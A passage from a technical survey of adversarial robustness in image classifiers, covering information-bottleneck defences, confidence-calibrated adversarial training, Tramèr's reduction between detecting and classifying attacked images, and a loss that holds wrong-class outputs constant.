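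### The variational bottleneck

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real photographs, because the formula requires the probability of every possible image. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both terms with bounds that a network can be trained on. For each image, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in the hidden layer. It then draws $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and a decoder $q$ predicts the label from $z$.

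The decoder gives a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$, since no decoder can predict the label better than the true probabilities allow. The upper bound on $I(Z;X)$ comes from comparing each image's distribution of $z$ with a fixed reference $r(z)$, a standard normal distribution. The loss for one image is then

$$\ell_{\text{VIB}} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big].$$

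The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. For a single hidden number $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the second is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is 0 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, because $z$ is then noise that carries no information about the image. It rises to 2 when the mean is 2, and to 3.8 if the standard deviation also shrinks to 0.1. Recording an image's position precisely therefore incurs a larger penalty than recording it roughly.

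Compression did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The best MNIST network had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a small network on features from an existing classifier. With the penalty, it reached 80.12% accuracy while keeping about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.87% and more than 10,000 bits without it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to zero, while the bottleneck networks did much better over a wide range of $\beta$. On ImageNet, the attacker tried to make each network classify 30 images as "soccer ball". This worked every time on the ordinary network but only 17 times on the bottleneck network, where the average perturbation had to be almost seven times as large. But the bottleneck network still misclassified all 30 attacked images.

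One MNIST result also casts doubt on compression as the cause of the robustness. The networks resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack surprisingly well even when $\beta$ was practically zero and the penalty had almost no effect. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's roughly quadratic shape.

### How much survived stronger attacks

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) repeated the MNIST experiments and again found large gains under FGSM. Some networks stayed above 10% accuracy even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniformly grey, so FGSM was evidently missing adversarial examples. Under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.2, restarting the attack from more random points drove accuracy to zero. At a budget of 0.1, repeated restarts could make the bottleneck networks less accurate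 than the undefended one.

On CIFAR-10 they also tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, which Ian Fischer and Alexander Alemi had reported in 2020 could outperform adversarial training. It compares each image with a reference distribution for its own class instead of one shared reference. Both distributions have a variance of 1, so the penalty reduces to

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \mu(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2,$$

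half the squared distance between an image's representation and its class centre. Apart from its weight, this is the formula of the MMC loss, whose robustness had all but disappeared in the 2020 re-evaluation. The differences are that the centres are learned, the network adds noise, and cross-entropy remains in the loss.

Some undefended networks in this experiment had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network. A combination of AutoAttack and a second strong attack reduced the accuracy of all the undefended networks to zero. The bottleneck networks' results varied with the random starting weights, and the best one kept 15.8% accuracy.

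The gain on MNIST disappeared completely, and on CIFAR-10 only some networks kept a small part of it. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks improve robustness. They attribute the earlier results to gradient masking, in which the loss was flat or irregular around many images, so an attack that followed its gradient made little progress.

### Entropic retraining

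In 2020, Sperl and Böttinger (2020), in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, tried to reproduce the effect of adversarial training without generating any attacks. They began by measuring how adversarial training changes a network. For the activations $h_{ij}$ of layer $i$ they computed

$$E_i = -\sum_j h_{ij} \log h_{ij}, \qquad E_T = \frac{E_1 - E_M}{M-1},$$

where $M$ is the number of layers. In a small MNIST network, $E_T$ rose as adversarial training made the network more robust. Their loss therefore adds the term $\lambda(\hat E_T - \sigma E_T)^2$ to cross-entropy, where $E_T$ is the original network's value, $\hat E_T$ is the current one and $\sigma$ is a chosen factor. They set the target 65% above the original value on MNIST and 1% above it on CIFAR-10.

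$E_i$ applies the entropy formula to activations, which are not probabilities. An activation of 0.5 contributes 0.35 and an activation of 3 contributes −3.3, so a network can change $E_T$ by rescaling its activations without losing any information. A rise in $E_T$ during adversarial training also does not show that raising it by other means makes a network robust.

Sperl and Böttinger report the share of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors. The robust accuracies below combine this share with clean accuracy, for PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

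| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Under PGD, before | Under PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.05% | 97.73% | 0.1% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, second network | 99.13% | 99.07% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.10% | 85.60% | 0% | 14.4% |

The second MNIST network appears to beat Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained network, which scored just over 89%, but this is hard to believe without stronger tests. On LeNet-5, BIM succeeded on 3.48% of images and PGD on 14.48%. The two attacks differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so the gap suggests that the gradients at the clean images were misleading. Sperl and Böttinger left attacks aimed at their own method to future work. The higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from the 500 extra passes through the data, since the original training used only 50.

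### A kernel in place of mutual information

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which needs no noise in the network and no decoder. It starts with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. For a batch of $n$ images, one table $K_X$ holds the similarity of every pair of inputs and another, $K_Z$, the similarity of every pair of hidden representations. HSIC is large when the two tables have the same pattern:

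$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H).$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages from each table, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For the four pictures, cat and dog are coded as 1 and −1, as are black and white, and the similarity of two codes is their product. A layer that records only the species has an HSIC of 1.78 with both the label and the picture. If the layer also records the colour, its HSIC with the label stays at 1.78, but its HSIC with the picture doubles to 3.56. A layer that records only the colour has an HSIC of zero with the label. HSIC ranks these layers exactly as mutual information does, but unlike mutual information, it also changes when a network merely shrinks its activations.

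The method, called HBaR, adds two terms for each of the $M$ layers to cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{HBaR}} = \ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_x \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j).$$

The last term protects information about the label. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 10.03%, no better than guessing.

The paper also offers a theorem that, for a network with one output and normally distributed inputs, a low HSIC limits how much an attacker can change the output on average. The published proof has a gap because it bounds the average slope of the output in each input direction, then uses this as a bound on the average size of the slope. If the slope is 10 for half of the images and −10 for the rest, its average is zero but its average size is 10, and every image is easy to attack.

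Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with HBaR reached 95.35% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 34.85% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 95.32% and 8.57% for cross-entropy alone. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, HBaR raised accuracy under 40-step PGD only from 0% to 8.33%. Wang and colleagues call these gains modest, and the CIFAR-10 gain depends heavily on the weight $\lambda_x$. Accuracy under attack was 23.73% at a weight of 0.005, 34.85% at 0.006, 15.80% at 0.007, and no better than with cross-entropy at 0.008. Clean accuracy hardly changed over this range.

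Keeping less information about the input does not go with more robustness either. The last hidden layer of the best HBaR network had an HSIC of 6.07 with the input, compared with 3.45 for the ordinary network, which was much easier to attack. If the penalty worked by removing information about the input, the ordinary network should have been more robust. An accuracy of about 35% under 20-step PGD is also weak evidence of robustness, since some of Korshunova and colleagues' undefended networks scored higher on a very similar test and then fell to zero.

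### IB-RAR: choosing layers and removing channels

*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) kept the HSIC loss but tested whether every layer should have the penalty. Xu and colleagues trained a separate VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 for each block of layers, with the penalty on that block alone, and attacked it with 10-step PGD. Accuracy under attack was 0.05% or less for each of the first four convolutional blocks, 8.25% for the fifth, and 9.85% and 3.27% for the two fully connected layers after it. Penalizing the fifth block and both fully connected layers together gave 35.86%, compared with 25.61% for all layers. Because Xu and colleagues chose the layers by attacking the networks, the method still relies partly on adversarial examples, even though training uses only clean images.

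In a second step, IB-RAR removes features directly. Each channel of a convolutional layer maps where some pattern occurs in the image. IB-RAR uses HSIC again to measure how strongly each channel of the last convolutional layer depends on the label, then sets the 5% with the weakest dependence to zero, which is about 26 of 512 channels in VGG16.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy without adversarial training, with 10-step PGD at 8/255.

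| Training | VGG16, clean | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and channel removal | 89.41% | 0.16% | 92.41% | 0.00% |
| HSIC loss | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| HSIC loss and channel removal | 91.50% | 35.86% | 93.13% | 5.37% |

On VGG16, removing 5% of the channels nearly tripled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. This would be expected if the removed channels were useless to the classifier but useful to an attacker. However, the effect nearly disappeared on ResNet-18, and it did not occur in either network without the HSIC loss.

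IB-RAR is less robust to an attack designed for it. Xu and colleagues had PGD increase the whole IB-RAR loss instead of cross-entropy, which cut VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%. With 100 attack steps instead of 10, accuracy rose to 22.64%. A longer attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a shorter one, so the attack was not finding the most damaging perturbations, and worst-case accuracy is at most 15.38%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that IB-RAR is robust to this attack.

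### Combined with adversarial training

Both HSIC methods can also be added to adversarial training. The next table shows how this changed CIFAR-10 accuracy for standard PGD training and for TRADES. The first group used AutoAttack and the second used 10-step PGD, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Source | Base method and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
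| Wang and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-18 | 84.71% → 85.73% | 43.42% → 44.46% |
| Wang and colleagues | TRADES, ResNet-18 | 84.07% → 84.10% | 49.38% → 49.43% |
| Wang and colleagues | TRADES, WideResNet | 85.66% → 85.61% | 52.71% → 53.53% |
| Xu and colleagues | PGD, VGG16 | 75.02% → 76.22% | 42.45% → 45.09% |
| Xu and colleagues | TRADES, VGG16 | 73.44% → 80.63% | 43.92% → 44.13% |
| Xu and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-18 | 75.05% → 75.10% | 45.21% → 45.55% |

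HBaR's gains are small but fairly consistent, and most are larger than the variation over five training runs. The largest gain was on MNIST, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 86.62% to 91.57%. These gains are better evidence than the results without adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks are less prone to gradient masking and the test was stronger.

IB-RAR's gains are harder to interpret because its baselines were weak. Its ResNet-18 with PGD training and the new loss reached 75.10% on clean images and 45.55% under 10-step PGD. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 with PGD training alone had reached 84.71% and 49.37%. The seven-point gain in clean accuracy for TRADES on VGG16 may therefore partly make up for poor training settings.

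Later work has kept adversarial training as the main source of robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) extended a method by Kuang and colleagues in which a smaller network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. A penalty for differences between the two networks' hidden features replaces the compression term, so the loss no longer measures information about the input. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method reached 83.25% accuracy on clean images and 51.81% under AutoAttack. Adding a second teacher trained only on clean images raised these figures to 84.02% and 51.89%.

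Other papers apply the bottleneck to new problems. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) adapts it to training data with wrong labels and argues that the new version inherits the variational bottleneck's resistance to attacks, but the 2021 tests make that a weak guarantee. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies a conditional form to networks whose units communicate in brief pulses.

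### Which features compression removes

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) places a bottleneck after the language model BERT to filter out non-robust features and keep robust ones. The bottleneck objective rewards features for the information they carry about the label and penalizes them for the information they carry about the input. Neither quantity depends on how easily an attacker can change a feature, so the objective itself doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

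In the two-class task of Tsipras and colleagues, the objective can favour the fragile features. Korshunova and colleagues used a version with 100 weak features, whose average is again right more often than the strong feature. A layer that records only the sign of the strong feature keeps 0.71 bits about the label, while one that records only the sign of the weak features' average keeps 0.99. Both layers keep 1 bit about the input, so the second scores higher at every $\beta$, although Korshunova and colleagues had expected compression to favour the strong feature. In their experiment, the variational bottleneck did improve robustness on this task, but only when the network used its random noise at test time.

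Korshunova and colleagues also built a task in which compression should help. One feature ranges from -10 to 10, and its sign always gives the class. A second ranges from -1 to 1, and its sign gives the class 90% of the time, which adds nothing to the first. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which is 1 bit. The trained network used both features, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1. They could not say whether the approximate objective or the training procedure caused this.

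At best, then, compression removes useless or redundant features and keeps non-robust ones that add information about the label. HBaR's unchanged clean accuracy fits this, since losing features the network needed would have lowered it. IB-RAR's channel removal also keeps fragile channels that predict the label well, because they score high. When training uses only clean images, these penalties, like the MMC loss, miss features that only an attack activates.

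None of these experiments tested a detector. The second term of the variational bottleneck's loss could serve as a score for detecting attacks, because it measures how far each image's representation lies from the reference distribution. An attacker who knew about the score could add it to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did against a detector based on kernel density.

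## 2020–2022: training a classifier to reject attacks, and a limit on detection

Adversarial training penalises features that losses computed only on clean images miss, but it also trains the network to give the right answer with full confidence on every attacked image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; 2019, presented at a conference in 2020) still trains on attacked images, but changes the target so that the network becomes less confident as the perturbation grows. The system can then reject attacked images for their low confidence.

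### A target that fades with distance

Adversarial training sets a target for the network's output everywhere within the perturbation budget but not beyond it, and attacks just outside the budget often succeed. Stutz and colleagues suspected that the cause was training the network to be highly confident throughout the budget. A network cannot stay confident that a picture shows a cat however much the picture changes, because enough changes can turn it into a picture of a dog. Equal probabilities for all classes are a reasonable output at any distance from the original picture, so a network that learns to give them at the edge of the budget might keep giving them farther out.

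For an image of class $y$ with perturbation $\delta$, budget $\epsilon$ and $K$ classes, the target probabilities are

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $\rho$ is 10 in the experiments. With ten classes and a change of one tenth of the budget, $\lambda$ is $0.9^{10}$, or 0.349. The target is then 0.414 for the correct class and 0.065 for each of the others. At half the budget $\lambda$ is only 0.001, and the targets are 0.101 and 0.0999, which is almost uniform.

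The formula is the same as for label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the perturbation. Half of each training batch is clean and keeps its ordinary labels. For the other half, PGD searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest possible confidence, because an attack now succeeds only if the classifier makes a wrong prediction with confidence above the threshold.

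Stutz and colleagues also prove that the fading target can avoid a loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a task has only two possible inputs, exactly $\epsilon$ apart, and 70% of the data are cats at one point and 30% are dogs at the other. Adversarial training uses both "cat" and "dog" as labels at each point, so the classifier does best by answering "cat" everywhere, with an error of 30%. CCAT's target for an input moved by the full $\epsilon$ gives both classes equal probability, so the clean label determines the answer at each point and the error is zero.

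### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They measured robust error only on images for which the attacker could get some version past the threshold. Robust error is the share of these images with an accepted version that the network misclassifies. They ran seven kinds of attack, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the most damaging result for each image.

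The table gives errors on CIFAR-10, measured with rejection in every row except the first. Adversarial training used the same half-and-half batches as CCAT, but the TRADES network was much larger. CCAT trained only on the per-pixel attack with a budget of 0.03.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
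| Clean, with rejection | 7.4% | 15.5% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| Per-pixel change up to 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| Per-pixel change up to 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length up to 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes up to 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| Up to 10 pixels changed | 84.7% | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Three-pixel border replaced | 96.7% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 66.1% |

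CCAT was less robust than adversarial training against the attack used to train it, but considerably more robust against several other attacks, and its clean error was much closer to that of ordinary training. On MNIST, raising the per-pixel budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased CCAT's robust error only from 7.4% to 11.9%, while adversarial training's rose from 1.7% to 100%. CCAT also rejected every image built from random noise to get a high-confidence classification, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network accepted 75% of these images.

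The results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, suggested that the attacks had not found all of CCAT's errors. The best single run fooled CCAT on 23.6% of images, but all the runs together fooled it on 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded from CCAT's larger gap that it is harder to attack, but the gap would also appear if further runs could have found more errors.

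Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, later tested CCAT with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn and tries several step sizes. They measured the share of images for which the system accepted and correctly classified the clean version, and the attack found no altered version that the system accepted and misclassified. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, this share was 43.7% under one of Stutz and colleagues' attacks and 27.7% under the new one. At 16/255, the shares were 38.2% and 8.8%.

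The CIFAR-10 result is less of a reversal than it looks, because Stutz and colleagues' full set of attacks had already reduced CCAT's accuracy to about 32% and 8% at the two budgets. The change is larger on SVHN, where their published errors correspond to accuracies of about 61% and 47%, and the new attack left 45.3% and 9.1%, though the measures and thresholds differ slightly. CCAT's protection against larger per-pixel changes therefore failed on SVHN, but 75.5% accuracy remained on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the attacks that limit the perturbation in other ways, against which CCAT had achieved its best CIFAR-10 results.

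Other researchers trained networks to reject in different ways. *ATRO* (2020) gives each rejection a fixed penalty $c$, compared with a penalty of 1 for an error. With two classes, rejecting is no better than guessing if $c$ is one half or more, and the system can reject everything without penalty if $c$ is zero. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a second output that corrects the network's confidence. Under Chen and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, this method scored 48.8%, while adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold scored 50.0%. With 1,000 test images, that difference is within sampling error.

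### A learned response to the attacker's features

CCAT trains the network to respond with low confidence to images in which an attacker has activated a vulnerable feature. To do this, the network may need to keep detecting the feature. The losses that even out wrong-class outputs or limit the information in a layer are instead meant to keep such features out of the network or weaken their influence.

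CCAT may lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training because the network can still use a fine texture to identify cats in clean images, provided that it lowers its confidence when the texture looks tampered with. Stutz and colleagues did not measure which features their networks used, so this is only one possible explanation. The approach also has a weakness, since an attacker can look for a perturbation that activates the feature without lowering the network's confidence.

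### Robust error with a reject option

Most researchers assumed that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. Florian Tramèr, the first author of the 2020 re-evaluation that broke the MMC loss, proved that the two tasks are much closer than they seem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which appeared at a conference in 2022, begins by treating the classifier and its detector as a single system $f$. For each input, the system returns a class or the rejection symbol $\bot$. Its robust error with detection at budget $\epsilon$ is

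$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}\right],$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if the system misclassifies or rejects its clean version, or if it accepts and misclassifies any version within the budget. Suppose that out of 100 images, the system misclassifies five clean ones and rejects three others, and an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted for 20 of the rest. The robust error is 28%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 72%. A system that rejects everything has an error of 100%.

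### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem states that a detector with robust error $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$ yields a classifier, with no reject option, whose robust error at budget $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its answer.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that image.
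3. If no such image exists, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector handles a picture of a cat correctly at a budget of 8, and an attacker changes each pixel by at most 4. If the detector accepts the attacked picture, it must label it "cat", because the change is within the budget of 8. If it rejects the picture, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts the clean picture, which is at most 4 away. The search may find a different accepted image, but that image is at most 4 from the attacked picture and so at most 8 from the clean one, which means the detector also labels it "cat". The classifier is therefore right on every picture that the detector handles correctly, and its clean error is no higher than the detector's.

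The same argument underlies error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors never turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The reduction also works in the other direction. It turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that rejects any input with a differently classified image within $\epsilon/2$. The detector's robust error with detection at $\epsilon$ is no higher than the classifier's robust error at $\epsilon/2$. Unlike the first construction, this one can lower clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images near a decision boundary.

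Tramèr uses the theorem to extend known limits on classifiers to detectors. In the two-class task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19% against changes of 0.06. A system that accepts and correctly classifies 99% of clean inputs therefore has a robust accuracy with detection of at most 19% against changes of 0.12. (The paper prints half the classifier's perturbation size here, but the theorem gives double.) A network that keeps useful, non-robust features is therefore still vulnerable with a reject option, which at best doubles the perturbation needed to exploit them.

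### What the theorem does not forbid

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an exhaustive search would cover $9^{3072}$ images if each value can change by up to 4 in either direction. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matched it at half the budget. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which efficient algorithms cannot learn a robust classifier, and the theorem does not rule out good detectors for those tasks.

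Tramèr argues that this loophole probably matters little for real images. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust, and the main limit seems to be a lack of training data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the failures occur on new images. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience with current methods, so a new method could overturn it.

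The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two steps of size 4 never move an input more than 8 from where it started. Adversarial patches, which replace one small region of an image, have no such distance in their usual definition, because two patches in opposite corners make a change that no single patch of twice the size could cover. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes another setting outside the theorem. The attacker can submit any input, both sides have limited computing power, and the defender succeeds if it flags a batch of attacks at a noticeably different rate from a natural batch.

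### Checking published detectors

The theorem provides a quick test of a detection claim. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so the detector's designers have either made a breakthrough in classification or used attacks that were too weak.

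Most papers do not report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr derives a lower bound from the rates they do give:

$$1 - R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{clean error}),$$

where the false negative rate is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The bound may count the same image more than once, so the actual claim can be stronger. A single AUROC, like those reported for reverse cross-entropy, is not enough to calculate it.

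Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best known at the time. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. The gap was much smaller for the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues, which implied 43% where the best classifier had 36%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account, and later attacks broke several of them.

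Two results by Raghuram and colleagues show that a test with adaptive attacks can also fail the check. On CIFAR-10, their detector had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and flagged at most 20% of clean images. This gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean length of 4, while the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a length of 2. On MNIST, they allowed a length of 8.9, more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that length could replace most of the images with real examples of a different digit.

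A claim can pass the check and still be wrong. A single attack left CCAT with 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the comparison figure of 79%, but a stronger attack lowered that accuracy by 16 points. The comparison figure also needs updating as classifiers improve. A detector tested at 16/255 should now be compared with the 75.28% that the best classifier in Bunzel's survey reached at 8/255. Chyou and colleagues' 2023 results can be compared in the same way.

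For certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, the results for the best detector and the best classifier closely matched the theorem. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

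### Later objections and refinements

Chen and colleagues object that Tramèr's definition lets a system reject altered images without penalty, however small the change. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed sign, for example, may need human help. They found that for 99.3% of MNIST images, CCAT rejects at least one version with a change of 0.02 or less per pixel, about 5 on the 0–255 scale. This happens because CCAT is trained to be less confident on altered images. With a training budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target confidence to 0.55.

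Their alternative measure also counts a rejection as an error if the change is within a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the budget. At $\alpha = 0$ it equals Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it equals ordinary robust error. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 72.3% at $\alpha = 0$ and 100% at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Chen and colleagues built a practical version of Tramèr's detector. It runs ten steps of PGD on each input to an adversarially trained classifier, with a budget of about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale, and rejects the input if the predicted class changes. An attacker must therefore push an image well past the decision boundary to get a wrong answer accepted. With TRADES as the classifier, rejection raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 48.7% to 57.1% under attacks designed for the detector. The error stayed at 42.9% even when rejecting an image perturbed by up to a tenth of the attack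 budget counted as an error. The improvement is much smaller than most of the claims Tramèr examined, which makes it easier to believe.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied the same construction to a setting where the defender sees the unlabelled test images, including the attacked ones, before choosing a classifier. In theory, this approach can tolerate perturbations three times as large with rejection as without it, although it may fail to find a suitable classifier. The practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the paper cites. A system that has to answer each image as it arrives cannot use this method.

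Recent papers still report large gains from detection. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that a detector raised accuracy under an adaptive attack from 55.88% to 83.08% for an adversarially trained classifier, and from 6.84% to 77.44% for a much weaker one. These figures appear to count an attacked image as safe if the classifier is right or the detector flags it. To apply Tramèr's check, a reader would also have to subtract the clean images that the system misclassifies or rejects, then compare the result with a classifier's accuracy under attacks with half the budget.

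*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) looks for a faster detector whose decisions come with a proof. An attack with a limited budget cannot move an image far past the decision boundary, so the detector rejects images whose margin, the classifier's lead for its chosen class, is too small.

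## 2023: a loss that holds the wrong-class outputs constant

A detector built on Tramèr's theorem has to search the area around every input. At a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chyou and colleagues presented a detector that needs much less computation. It compares the largest and smallest of the classifier's ten logits with two fixed thresholds. This would not work well on an ordinary network, because an attacker can change every logit. They therefore devoted most of their work to a training procedure meant to leave only the true class's output open to attack.

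### Features for "why it is not a dog"

Chyou and colleagues began with a network trained with cross-entropy. They used a PGD attack that ignored the training loss and only tried to raise the class 0 logit on inputs from other classes. The logit rose easily. They took this as evidence that the network had learned features for its false outputs, the logits of the wrong classes. They understood these features as grounds for ruling a class out and considered them unnecessary.

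If training removed the useless features, an attack should not change the wrong-class outputs. An attacker could still lower the correct-class output, but the detector could then flag the picture because no output would be high.

Holding the false outputs constant is difficult because no part of the network produces only false outputs. The dog logit is a single function of the pixels, and it is the true output for a picture of a dog but a false output for a picture of a cat. Because it has to rise for dogs, the network must contain features that raise it, and an attacker can try to add those features to the picture of the cat.

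Suppose an ordinary network computes its dog logit as 4 times a measure of dog features minus 3 times a measure of cat features. A clean cat scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so its dog logit is −3. An attacker who can shift each measure by 0.5 raises the logit to 0.5, a gain of 3.5. A loss that holds the dog logit constant on everything except dogs would push the weight on cat features towards zero. If that weight reaches zero, the clean cat's dog logit is 0, but the same attacker can raise it to 2 by adding dog features, because their weight is still 4.

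Dog features added to a cat image would raise the dog logit unless the network relied on features that a small perturbation cannot imitate, such as overall shape. A loss computed on clean images does not select for such features, because fragile and robust dog features are both absent from clean cat images and so both leave the dog logit constant there. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments had shown that small perturbations carry fragile features of real classes. Chyou and colleagues cite this work for the idea that attacks combine features learned from the training data, but its results count against their expectation that the wrong-class outputs will stay constant.

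The experiment with class 0 cannot show whether the attack raised the logit by removing evidence against the class or by adding evidence for it. Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on perturbed pictures, and doing the same here could have shown whether the perturbations contained useful features of class 0.

### One level for every false output

The first of the two new losses covers all the false outputs in a training batch at once. With $F$ for this set, $n$ for its size and $z_f$ for each logit in it, the loss is

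$$\ell_{\text{false}} = -\sum_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n} \log\big(n\,\sigma_f\big), \qquad \sigma_f = \frac{e^{z_f}}{\sum_{g \in F} e^{z_g}}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax of the false outputs, and it is zero exactly when those outputs are all equal. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has 1,152 false outputs, nine per image.

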